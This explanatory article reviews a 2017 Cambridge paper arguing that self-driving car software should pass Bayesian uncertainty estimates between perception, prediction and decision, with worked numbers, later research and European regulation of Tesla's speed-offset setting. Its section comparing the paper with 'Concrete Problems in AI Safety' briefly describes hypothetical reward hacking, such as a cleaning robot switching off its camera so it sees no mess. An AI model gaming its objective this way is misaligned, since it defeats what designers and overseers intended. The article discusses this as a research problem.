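# "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" (2017): The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning in Self-Driving Cars

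## What is the paper, and what does it ask of self-driving cars?

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety: Advantages of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) is a research paper about the software of self-driving cars. Its seven authors, Rowan McAllister, Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall, Mark van der Wilk, Amar Shah, Roberto Cipolla and Adrian Weller, all worked in the Department of Engineering at the University of Cambridge. Gal and Weller also had posts at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Kendall presented the paper at the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and it appears on pages 4745 to 4753 of the proceedings, in the track on AI and autonomy.

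"Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" proposes that every software component in a self-driving car should estimate how uncertain its output is and pass that uncertainty to the next component as input. The estimates would come from Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that give neural networks probability distributions over their weights or outputs. The paper is a research agenda that lists open problems, sketches possible solutions, works through an invented near-collision at an intersection and shows a few images from prototype vision systems. It reports no driving tests of the proposed design, on a road or in simulation, so only argument supports its claim that the design would avert a crash.

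McAllister and colleagues start from the harm caused by ordinary driving, which kills 1.25 million people a year worldwide and injures roughly a hundred for every death. Most crashes involve human error. Self-driving cars could reduce these deaths and injuries, and give independence to people who cannot drive. But people will not use a car that frightens them, however safe it is, so McAllister and colleagues also ask what would make passengers feel safe.

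### The driving pipeline

A *driving pipeline* is the chain of software components that turns sensor data into steering and braking. The paper's pipeline has three stages. The perception stage uses raw data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to determine what surrounds the car, how far away it is and where the car itself is. The prediction stage estimates where other vehicles and pedestrians will go next, but only about 3.3 seconds ahead, given a lidar range of about 100 metres and a speed of about 30 metres per second. The decision stage then picks a route and a path along the road, and issues commands to the motors.

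Most perception algorithms of the time passed on a *hard prediction*, a single answer that the next component treats as certain. Suppose the vision software rates a shape at the kerb as 70% likely to be a bin and 30% likely to be a child. With a hard prediction, it passes on only "bin", and later components can't recover the 30% chance of a child. A *probabilistic prediction* includes both probabilities, so the planning software can slow the car in case the shape is a child.

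"Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" acknowledges that roboticists had attached probabilities to sensor readings for decades, but says that components accepting probabilities as input were missing. Its authors knew of no work on a scene-prediction component that took in uncertainty about whether an object existed or where it was. The brakes need one definite command, so the uncertainty must eventually be resolved, but the paper calls for doing this only at the last step.

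"Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" starts from the premise that components can each pass their own tests and still fail together, because errors travel downstream. Three components that are each right 99% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, are all right at once only about 97% of the time (0.99³ ≈ 0.970). A component can also work correctly on a wrong input. If perception wrongly labels an object "bin", the prediction component may forecast that it will stay put, and tests of that component would show no fault because the forecast is correct for the label. The paper's real-world example is the first fatal crash of a car under an assisted driving system. According to the paper, perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and the motion planner acted on the mistake.

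### Training the parts together

Engineers often build and test the components separately, which makes each one easier to validate. *End-to-end learning* trains all of them together for the final driving task. The paper's argument for this approach is that a component trained in isolation gets no information about what the driving task requires. A perception network trained alone may be rewarded as much for outlining the clouds correctly as for outlining the car directly in front. Training it on the quality of the driving directs its capacity to the car. Kendall makes the point more bluntly in his conference slides (2017), where he follows a list of the separate modules, from object tracking to motor control, with a slide that reads "This doesn't scale…".

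Training the whole system end to end takes a lot of data, because the mapping from pixels to steering commands is complicated and the system learns slowly from a single signal at the end of the chain (whether the car drove well). "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" proposes a compromise that keeps the three stages. Engineers would first train the components separately and then tune them jointly, while still scoring each component on its own task through *auxiliary losses* (a loss is the score that a network learns to reduce). Every component would use Bayesian deep learning, partly so that the uncertainties they pass on can be combined and partly because uniform code is simpler to maintain.

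The authors acknowledge a drawback to keeping the stages. A chain that predicts first and decides afterwards assumes that other road users will do the same thing whatever the car does, but drivers respond to each other when merging or at a four-way stop. If the software ignores the effect of the car's own moves, the places where others might be in three to ten seconds could cover the entire road, which leaves a cautious planner with nowhere to go. The authors propose computing predictions and decisions jointly.

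### The three themes

The paper groups its problems under safety, interpretability and compliance. Safety means driving reliably in every reasonable situation, and the authors think it crucial that the software recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. They use uncertainty to measure this. The less a scene resembles the training data, the more uncertainty the software should report and the more cautiously the car should drive. The authors concede that existing approximations can understate uncertainty, that repeated sampling from a network may be too slow for a moving car, and that engineers still need ways to detect a model built on wrong assumptions. They also leave open whether a team that wants better performance should work on its uncertainty estimates or simply on a better model.

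### Interpretability

An interpretable system gives people some insight into its outputs and decisions. McAllister and colleagues want interpretability to show passengers what the car is doing and why, so that they trust it, and to help the public understand the technology well enough to overcome "a reasonable fear of the unknown". It should also let engineers examine a model to check it against safety standards, and let insurers and courts review the reasons for a decision when something goes wrong.

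The insight might take the form of a picture, a sentence, or an alarm that sounds when the software has no good answer and the passenger must take control. The paper's main interest is in letting passengers question the car. In its example, a passenger asks why the car suddenly shifted left and hears that it was giving a cyclist on the right more space. The paper does not explain how to build this. Its technical discussion covers saliency maps and intermediate outputs, which mostly yield pictures that are more useful to engineers than to passengers.

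A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's output. One method computes how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, though the resulting maps are often poor. Another alters patches of the image and records how the output changes. A 2017 refinement counts a patch as relevant only if it matters to the output and could not easily be guessed from the rest of the image. Bojarski and colleagues had by then studied a network that steers a car, and found that its decisions depended most on the edges of other cars and the lane markings just ahead. That is reassuring, but roughly what anyone would hope for on an ordinary road. The harder test is an unusual scene where the network relies on the wrong thing. The Cambridge authors judged these methods to be in their infancy.

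*Intermediate outputs* are human-readable products of each stage: a depth map, an estimate of motion, a forecast of where others will go, or a *semantic segmentation*, which colours every pixel by what it belongs to (road, tree, building). An end-to-end system needs them most, because without them an engineer sees only the input pixels and the output steering commands. The network learns to produce them through the same auxiliary losses that speed up training, and people can inspect them when the car makes a mistake.

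The paper briefly mentions a limitation of readable outputs. The network must be free to form whatever internal representation leads to the best driving, so a readable output may show only part of what the decision was based on. For example, even if a depth map looks correct, the car may have braked for some other reason.

Bayesian deep learning can map how uncertain a network is about each part of an image, and "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" shows two such maps. In the first, of a street scene, uncertainty is highest along the borders between classes and on distant or unfamiliar objects. The second comes from software that estimates distance by comparing the views of two cameras. The software gets the distance to a red car's reflective, transparent window wrong, and the map shows high uncertainty there. An engineer could use such a map to partly explain why a car slowed,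 for example because the software had no confident label for one patch of the image. "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" also suggests altering parts of the input and tracing how the uncertainty changes, in perception and further down the pipeline, to help locate its source. However, two illustrative images cannot establish how often high uncertainty coincides with a real error, and the maps would not reveal errors that the network makes with high confidence.

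Would any of this make passengers trust the car? The authors assert that trust increases when people can see that a product bases its decisions on things a human finds reasonable, and they cite no experiment for it. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox*, ran one that bears on the question. They put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and gave each of them three automated rides through a simulated town, in varying order, each lasting four to five and a half minutes. A voice explained the car's actions. On one ride the explanations were vague ("stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane"). On another they were specific, and one of the 22 was wrong, because it described a car as a van. On the remaining ride they were just as specific, and 12 of 24 were wrong. The driving itself was sound every time, since the researchers had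 arranged that the errors never affected it. After each ride the participants filled in seven-point scales, with these averages:

| Explanations on the ride | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Accurate, detailed explanations did almost no better than vague ones. The difference of 0.04 in perceived safety is not statistically significant, although the study's abstract reads as if it were. When the details were wrong half the time, anxiety was more than a point higher than on either of the other rides, a significant difference, and perceived safety was about a point lower than on the mostly accurate ride. Every ride included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining is better than staying silent, which is the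 comparison required to support the 2017 claim.

The drop in felt safety may not count against explanations. People who learn that a car's software mistakes pedestrians for cyclists have good reason to worry, because such a mistake might matter on a real road, unlike in this simulator. The explanations may therefore have worked as intended. If so, the goals of interpretability conflict, because engineers want to see every perception error, but passengers feel less safe when they see those errors.

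None of the rides included a display of uncertainty, and the wrong explanations sounded as confident as the right ones. Omeiza and colleagues cite earlier work by Kunze and colleagues in which a heartbeat animation showed operators how uncertain the automation was and helped them calibrate their trust. That is closer to the Cambridge proposal, though the animation was for operators with a job to do rather than passengers who might be reading a book.

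### Compliance

For compliance, the authors ask that a car follow its passengers' wishes as well as the law and social norms. They motivate the part about passengers with the example of someone who rides with a stranger and soon wishes the driver would slow down or give the cyclist ahead more room. A human driver can notice that a passenger looks uneasy or is holding something delicate, and drive more gently. The cars of 2017 could not, so the authors expected passengers to make frequent explicit requests. They suggest a "vehicle-to-user" protocol to carry those requests, similar to the protocols through which vehicles would exchange messages with each other and with roadside infrastructure. They give few details, and don't list the permitted requests or explain what happens when two passengers disagree.

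A car that learned its passenger's tastes would be better still. It would have to learn from few examples, since no passenger will correct a car thousands of times. The paper suggests transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned elsewhere, and forms of reinforcement learning (learning from trial and feedback) that need few trials.

The car should accept only requests that are safe and legal, which Kendall's slides call "back seat driving" within a safe envelope. The paper argues from liability that this limit protects passengers if there is a crash, while the manufacturer has to weigh the flexibility it offers against its own legal risk. Enforcing the limit would mean combining explicit traffic rules, which vary by region, with a neural network that learns from examples. The introduction raises this problem and promises to comment on it, but the section on compliance offers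 no method.

Near its end, "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" observes that a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move, so some trade-off between safety and other aims is unavoidable. It allows that the user might adjust this trade-off, which raises the question of how far a user can go before the request is no longer safe or legal.

Tesla has since sold a dial of this kind with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road and intervene when necessary. In Europe, FSD came with a setting called Speed Offset, which let the driver choose a margin of up to 50% above the legal speed limit. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, Just Auto reported. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the EU reject FSD unless Tesla removed the function, according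 to GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026). The agency objected to "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits", according to *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026), from newmobility.news. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) called the function a breach of existing regulations in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

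Tesla partly gave way by asking to lower the maximum margin to 10%, which RDW approved on 3 November 2026, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, the setting also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and Germany had made the 10% cap a condition of its support. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Even at 10%, the car still accepts a request to break the speed limit, which it would refuse under the 2017 paper's rule.

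In the United States, Tesla's FSD has offered driving modes from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and some drivers reported that Mad Max exceeded posted limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, asked Tesla about the mode in October 2025 and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*. An Estonian official gave much the same reason for approving FSD despite worries about speeding. McAllister and colleagues wanted the car to refuse a request to speed and so protect the passenger from liability, whereas FSD grants the request and leaves the driver liable. However, they were writing about fully autonomous vehicles, which have no driver to hold responsible.

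Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has indicated that American owners will not get back a control that let them set a top speed, and the company is instead training FSD to suit its occupants' preferences, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能* (2026). This is close to the individualised learning that the Cambridge authors asked for. It also makes their legal limit harder to enforce, because a learned habit of driving fast has no number in a settings menu that a regulator could cap at 10%.

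## How would passing uncertainty from perception to decision prevent a crash?

McAllister and colleagues base their safety argument on a hypothetical intersection. A self-driving car is about to drive straight through, and an oncoming car intends to turn across its path. The perception software detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception passes on "not in the turning lane, not indicating" as fact, the prediction software receives no sign of a turn, and the cars crash. If perception passes on probabilities instead, the decision software can account for a possible turn and brake, even if those probabilities favor the wrong answers. Whether this works depends on where the probabilities come from and how good they are.

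### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, such as an over-exposed image or a blank wall. Training on more images does not reduce it, but better sensing can, as McAllister and colleagues note in their conference slides. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the model itself. Many different networks could fit the same training data and still disagree about a new scene, and more data of the right kind would rule some of them out. The Cambridge authors therefore treat epistemic uncertainty as a measure of how familiar a scene is. At the intersection, glare on the oncoming car's indicator would cause aleatoric uncertainty, and a lane layout absent from the training data would cause epistemic uncertainty.

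More data is only sure to reduce epistemic uncertainty if it is the right kind. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that "can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this is false if "data" means more of the same. In his example, every training input is of type A, and its label is a coin flip. The label of a type B input is a hidden bit, fixed in advance. A model remains completely uncertain about type B however many type A examples it sees, but a single type B example would remove that uncertainty. Similarly, training on a million more ordinary crossroads might not reduce a car's uncertainty about a layout it has never seen. Young also shows that if the new type makes up a small share of the data, the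 number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Training an ordinary network produces one value for each of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It starts from a prior distribution p(W), and Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution, given the training inputs X and their labels Y:

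p(W | X, Y) = p(Y | X, W) × p(W) / p(Y | X)

The posterior gives more probability to weights that explain the training data well. An ideal prediction would average the outputs of every possible set of weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. But the posterior's denominator, p(Y | X), is an average over all weights, and nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. Engineers therefore choose a simpler distribution, q(W), and fit it as closely to the posterior as they can.

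Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a cheap q(W) in something many networks already used. Dropout means switching off random units of a network during training, which stops it from fitting its training data too closely. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this training also fits an approximate posterior, for a probabilistic model known as a deep Gaussian process. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, has four steps:

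1. Engineers train the network with dropout as usual.
2. They leave dropout on when the network is in use, although the normal practice is to turn it off.
3. The network processes the same image T times, with different random units switched off each time. Each pass amounts to drawing one set of weights from q(W).
4. The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the epistemic uncertainty.

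Kendall and Gal combined this with a way to learn aleatoric uncertainty. Their network has two outputs for each pixel, a prediction ŷ (the distance to a surface, say) and a variance σ̂². Nobody has to label the training images with correct variances, because the network learns them from its loss, which for each pixel is

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

where y is the true value. A large σ̂² shrinks the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the logarithm, so a network that reported high variance everywhere would score badly. For an error of a given size, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the squared error. The network thus learns to estimate how wrong it is likely to be.

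Over T passes, the total variance is

Var(y) ≈ [mean of ŷ² − (mean of ŷ)²] + mean of σ̂²

The part in brackets measures how much the passes disagree, which is the epistemic uncertainty, and the mean of σ̂² is the aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose three passes put an oncoming car 38, 40 and 42 metres away, each with a variance of 4. The epistemic part is about 2.7 and the aleatoric part is 4, so the total variance is about 6.7, a standard deviation of about 2.6 metres. If all three passes had given 40 metres, the epistemic part would be zero. For categories such as "in the turning lane", the method averages the probabilities from the passes.

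### The intersection in numbers

McAllister and colleagues put no numbers on their intersection, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Perception gives a probability of 0.35 that the oncoming car is in the turning lane. A car in that lane turns with probability 0.9, and a car outside it turns with probability 0.02. The prediction software combines these:

P(turn) = 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.328

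If the oncoming car turns and the self-driving car proceeds, they crash half the time. The penalty is 1000 for a crash and 20 for braking, in arbitrary units. The expected penalty for proceeding is 0.328 × 0.5 × 1000 = 164, so the car brakes. The table compares this result with the results for two other perception outputs.

| Output of perception | P(turn) | Expected cost of proceeding | Cost of braking | Action |
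|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in turning lane | 0.328 | 164 | 20 | Brake |
| Hard "not in turning lane" | 0.02 | 10 | 20 | Proceed |
| 1% in turning lane | 0.0288 | 14.4 | 20 | Proceed |

In all three rows perception gives the wrong answer the higher probability, and the car brakes only in the row where perception's output is substantially uncertain. The bottom row is a problem for the proposal. Every component passes on probabilities, as "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" proposes, but the car still drives into the intersection because perception is overconfident and its error carries through to the decision.

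With these penalties, the car should brake whenever the probability of a turn exceeds 4%, which happens once perception assigns the turning lane a probability above about 2.3%. The outcome therefore depends on whether perception can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and engineers would need hundreds of comparable intersections to check that it can. A threshold this low also causes a lot of unnecessary braking, since even when the probability of a turn is 35%, the oncoming car goes straight about two times in three.

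### Would an ordinary classifier do?

The intersection example compares "standard deep learning" with hard predictions to Bayesian deep learning with probabilistic ones, so it changes both the type of network and the type of prediction. Ordinary classifiers already produce probabilities, through a final step called *softmax* that turns the network's raw scores into numbers that sum to one. If an ordinary classifier gave the turning lane a 35% probability and the pipeline passed that on, the car would still brake. The example therefore supports passing on probabilities, but it gives no reason to make the network Bayesian.

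The case for a Bayesian network has to rest on epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani argue that people often mistake softmax outputs for the model's confidence. A network fits a curve to its training data, and far from that data the curve may reach an extreme value, which softmax turns into a probability near 1. Other curves that fit the data equally well might go in the opposite direction there. Suppose an ordinary network, run once on an image of an unfamiliar intersection, gives the turning lane a probability of 1%. Five dropout passes of a Bayesian network on the same image might give 1%, 5%, 90%, 2% and 77%, which average 35%. With these invented figures, a car using the ordinary network would proceed, while one using the Bayesian network would brake.

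Real networks can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but imperfectly. Kendall and Gal trained a network to label road scenes from CamVid, a set of 367 training images, and then showed it photographs of indoor rooms. Average epistemic variance rose nearly ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8 (in thousandths), so the measure did respond to an unfamiliar setting. Aleatoric entropy also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264, although they concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise for images unlike the training data. In a similar test with a network that estimates distance, aleatoric variance stayed roughly flat, from 0.485 to 0.461, while epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87.

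The same results also make epistemic variance harder to use as an alarm. A distance network trained on only a quarter of the outdoor images had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on ordinary outdoor test images, higher than the fully trained network's 4.87 on indoor ones. Engineers would therefore have to set the alarm threshold separately for each network. The indoor images are also an easy test, because a living room differs more from a typical road scene than an odd lane layout does. Kendall and Gal found that on familiar images, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty ranked pixels by reliability in much the same way. This suggests that aleatoric uncertainty, which takes less computation, is nearly as useful on those images.

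Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the distinction has misled researchers. One of them, Mark van der Wilk, also co-wrote the 2017 driving paper. They argue that people use the two terms for several different mathematical quantities, and they single out Kendall and Gal's claim about unfamiliar data as misleading. A model's uncertainty reflects its own assumptions, which may be wrong, so it may not rise when the model meets unfamiliar data. The only way to find out is to compare the model's predictions with what happens.

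### What each layer takes in and passes on

Every estimate that perception makes, including that of the car's own position, should come with its uncertainty. Even within the perception layer, Bayes' rule can use these uncertainties to combine several sensors' estimates into one that is more certain than any of them alone. For example, if a camera and a lidar independently estimate a distance with variances of 4 and 1, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8 (assuming bell-shaped errors).

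The output could be a set of samples, each a complete version of the scene. In one sample the oncoming car is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing, and in another it is in the next lane with no indicator. Samples preserve the link between lane and indicator, which would be lost if each had a separate probability. But processing enough samples to be useful may take too long in a moving car, and McAllister and colleagues say that finding a compact form that preserves epistemic uncertainty is an open problem.

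The prediction layer should take in this uncertain scene and produce an uncertain forecast, such as a map of the probability that something will occupy each patch of road. The Cambridge researchers knew of no existing method that did this, but they sketched one. For each object, the software would spread the forecast over every place the object might be now, then multiply the result by the probability that the object exists.

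Suppose a possible pedestrian has a 60% chance of being real and, if real, is in one of three neighbouring patches with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The system forecasts that the pedestrian is equally likely to stay put or move one patch forward. Four patches then have occupancy probabilities of 0.075, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.075, which sum to 0.6. A system that discards detections below 70% would show the planner an empty road.

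Such cut-offs remained common. According to *QuAD* (2024), a paper on motion planning, two of the main weaknesses of the usual three-stage design are that detection uncertainty does not reach the prediction stage and that the planner receives no information about objects below the confidence threshold. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) avoids the problem with a network that produces occupancy maps from the lidar data, a road map and the planned route, without first making a list of objects. The planner therefore receives information about unlikely objects as well as likely ones. *SUPER-AD* (2025) gives its planner a dense map of perception uncertainty.

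The decision layer should consider the range of possible futures and choose the action with the best expected outcome, as in the braking calculation. Traditional planners divide the road into free space and obstacles, but that division becomes unclear when positions are uncertain. A few planners could handle this by 2017. The car's own motion is also uncertain, especially on gravel or dirt, where it may slip.

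A decision layer that receives uncertainty estimates can also act to reduce that uncertainty, for example by moving the car to get a better view. In the intersection example, braking immediately incurs a loss of 20. Suppose the car could first learn for certain which lane the oncoming car is in. It would then brake 35% of the time, with a loss of 20, and proceed 65% of the time, with an expected loss of 10. The average loss is 13.5, which is 6.5 less than braking immediately, so the car should look first if looking adds a loss of less than 6.5. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action.

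By this standard, much uncertainty is harmless. If the self-driving car faces a red light, it will stop whichever lane the other car is in, so knowing the lane has no value. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) builds a driving system on this principle. The system samples plausible versions of the scene, calculates the planning cost for each, and estimates how much the car would gain from removing the uncertainty.

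### The cost of repeated passes

Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process one image on a high-end graphics card of the time. Estimating aleatoric uncertainty added almost nothing to this time, because it is just another output of the network. Estimating epistemic uncertainty required 50 dropout passes, which often made the network 50 times slower, taking 7.5 seconds per image. A car at 30 metres per second travels 225 metres in that time, more than twice the range of its lidar. According to McAllister and colleagues, driving software generally predicts no more than about 3.3 seconds ahead, so the period it could forecast would be over before perception had finished. Even with five passes, processing an image would take 0.75 seconds, during which the car would travel about 22 metres.

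Gal and Ghahramani had suggested running the passes at the same time, so that 50 would take no longer than one. Kendall and Gal found this difficult in practice because the graphics card ran short of memory. Networks that use dropout only in their last few layers need to repeat only those layers, but theirs used it throughout. They left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) still describes repeated passes as too slow for a self-driving car.

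Researchers have since looked for methods that need only one pass. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues, including Gal, 2021) presents a method called DDU, which estimates familiarity from a network's *features*, the internal numbers it computes before choosing a label. After training, DDU records where the features of each class usually lie. If a new pixel's features fall in a region where training examples were rare, epistemic uncertainty is high. This fails if the network gives strange objects the same features as familiar ones, so the training includes a constraint that keeps the features of different inputs apart.

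On a standard set of everyday photographs, DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, about as long as an ordinary softmax network (275) and far less than five dropout passes (1,577). It was also better than dropout at flagging the pixels that the network had got wrong. However, none of these untuned systems met the 200 milliseconds that Mukhoti and colleagues gave as a real-time limit.

The method did much worse when conditions changed. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested it on street photographs with added noise and blur, and on a driving simulator where the sun sank and the rain grew heavier. They measured how often a wrongly labelled pixel received a higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

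| Method | Corrupted street photographs | Simulated dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| SNGP (one pass) | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU (one pass) | 0.731 | 0.467 |

In the simulator, DDU scored slightly below chance. Postels and colleagues explain that features show how unusual an input is, but a network can label an unusual input correctly or a familiar one wrongly. SNGP, which changes the network's final layer so that its predictions become less certain for inputs far from the training data, did better. The ordinary softmax output did about as well as any method there, which strengthens the objection that passing on ordinary probabilities might be enough.

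*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses familiarity to correct a detector's stated probabilities instead of replacing them. It tests two systems that locate vehicles, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions, one using cameras and the other lidar. Checking the features took between 0.58 and 8.99 milliseconds on a modern data-centre graphics card, depending on the method. In simulated bad weather and sensor faults, the average gap between the camera system's stated confidence and how often its detections were right was 13.0 percentage points without correction. The best ordinary correction, which ignores familiarity, reduced the gap to 7.4 points, and adding familiarity reduced it only slightly further, to 7.2. Familiarity helped more when the system moved from Boston to Singapore, where it cut the gap from 5.1 points to 3.6.

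Six-pass dropout widened the camera system's calibration gap from 8.6 to 9.5 points, even in normal conditions. Each pass produced its own boxes around objects, and the software that merged them tended to lump together small neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

Fast methods can also detect kinds of objects that were missing from training, but with many false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports a feature-based method for lidar scans. When its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also flags about 40% of the points on known ones. It tends to flag cyclists, fences and poles, among other known objects, so a car that braked for every flagged point would be stopped most of the time.

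## How does the paper relate to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) appeared a year before the Cambridge paper and set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought public debate about AI accidents focused too much on superintelligence, and they wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They define an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

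"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's designer rewards it only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera, which is reward hacking. Scalable oversight concerns goals that people can check only occasionally. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask about every object. Safe exploration means trying new actions while avoiding disastrous ones, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in training and in use. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

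The Cambridge paper's title echoes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but its text has little to do with the earlier paper. McAllister and colleagues cite the 2016 paper once, at the start of their section on metrics, for the point that metrics and loss functions are hard to specify without unintended consequences. They don't explain their title or go through the earlier paper's five problems. Their conference slides list the 2016 paper on the last page as further reading.

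### Recognising the unfamiliar

The two papers' ideas are closest on distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues want a system that usually performs well when the data it meets in use differs from its training data, and that can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Their example is speech software trained on clean recordings, which mishears noisy speech but still reports high confidence. McAllister and colleagues want the same ability in a car, and would use epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar scenes.

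The two papers differ over method. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" surveys several families of methods without committing to one. One family assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not: p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x). Engineers can then weight each training example by p*(x) / p₀(x). If rain makes up 5% of the training images and 50% of the driving, each rainy image gets a weight of ten. This works badly when the two distributions are far apart, and it cannot make up for scenes missing from the training data, because there are no examples of them to weight. The assumption may also be false, since a flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead" in one country and "I'm coming through" in another. Engineers have few or no labels from the new conditions, so they cannot test the assumption, and Amodei and colleagues warn that the system could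 fail silently.

Other methods also assume a *well-specified* model, one whose range of possibilities includes the truth. Bayesian deep learning has the same weakness if that assumption is false, because a posterior can only assign probability to possibilities the engineers allowed. McAllister and colleagues still commit to Bayesian models, but they list misspecification as an open problem, along with how its errors might accumulate through the pipeline.

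This is an important question to leave open, because more data can make a misspecified model more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the software considers only two hypotheses about the oncoming cars in a lane, that 1% of them turn or that 5% do. In a new city, 20% turn. After the software observes 100 cars, 20 of which turn, Bayes' rule favours the 5% hypothesis by more than three trillion to one (5²⁰ × (0.95/0.99)⁸⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹², starting from even odds). The model now has almost no epistemic uncertainty, but its estimate is too low by a factor of four.

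Amodei and colleagues saw promise in methods that assume less. Some of these model only a system's errors, and estimate how often it is wrong on new, unlabelled data. Such a method might flag a strange junction without modelling how to drive through it. But machine-learning researchers had done little with these ideas by 2016, and Amodei and colleagues doubted whether they would scale to complex tasks.

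Compliance and interpretability for passengers have no direct counterpart among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which mentions transparency only in a list of related topics. Compliance overlaps a little with scalable oversight, since a car that learns a passenger's tastes from a few corrections is learning from scarce feedback. "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" recommends reinforcement learning in several places but never discusses how a car could explore safely.

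### Scores that reward bad driving

"Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" once, to introduce a problem that Amodei and colleagues would recognise as a wrong objective. With such an objective, a car can improve its score without driving better, for example by staying parked to avoid every collision.

Several datasets scored steering by root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between the network's steering angle and a human driver's. McAllister and colleagues object that this ignores where the driver meant to go. If half the drivers at a fork steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right, a network that always steers left has an error of about 42 degrees. A network that steers straight at the barrier between the two roads scores better, with an error of 30. They also think imitation is the wrong target for a car that should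 be much safer than a human driver. They would add levels above Level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, because Level 5 requires only what a human driver can manage.

Pixel accuracy, the usual score for labelling images, can stay high even when a network misses a person. In an image of a million pixels, a distant child might cover a thousand, so missing the child lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and labelling the edges of clouds more accurately could make up for that. McAllister and colleagues would count missed objects and false detections instead. For distances, they would measure how often an estimate falls within some tolerance. A network that is off by 5 centimetres everywhere is safer than one that is off by 1 centimetre on 99% of pixels and by 3 metres on the rest, but the second has a lower average error of about 4 centimetres.

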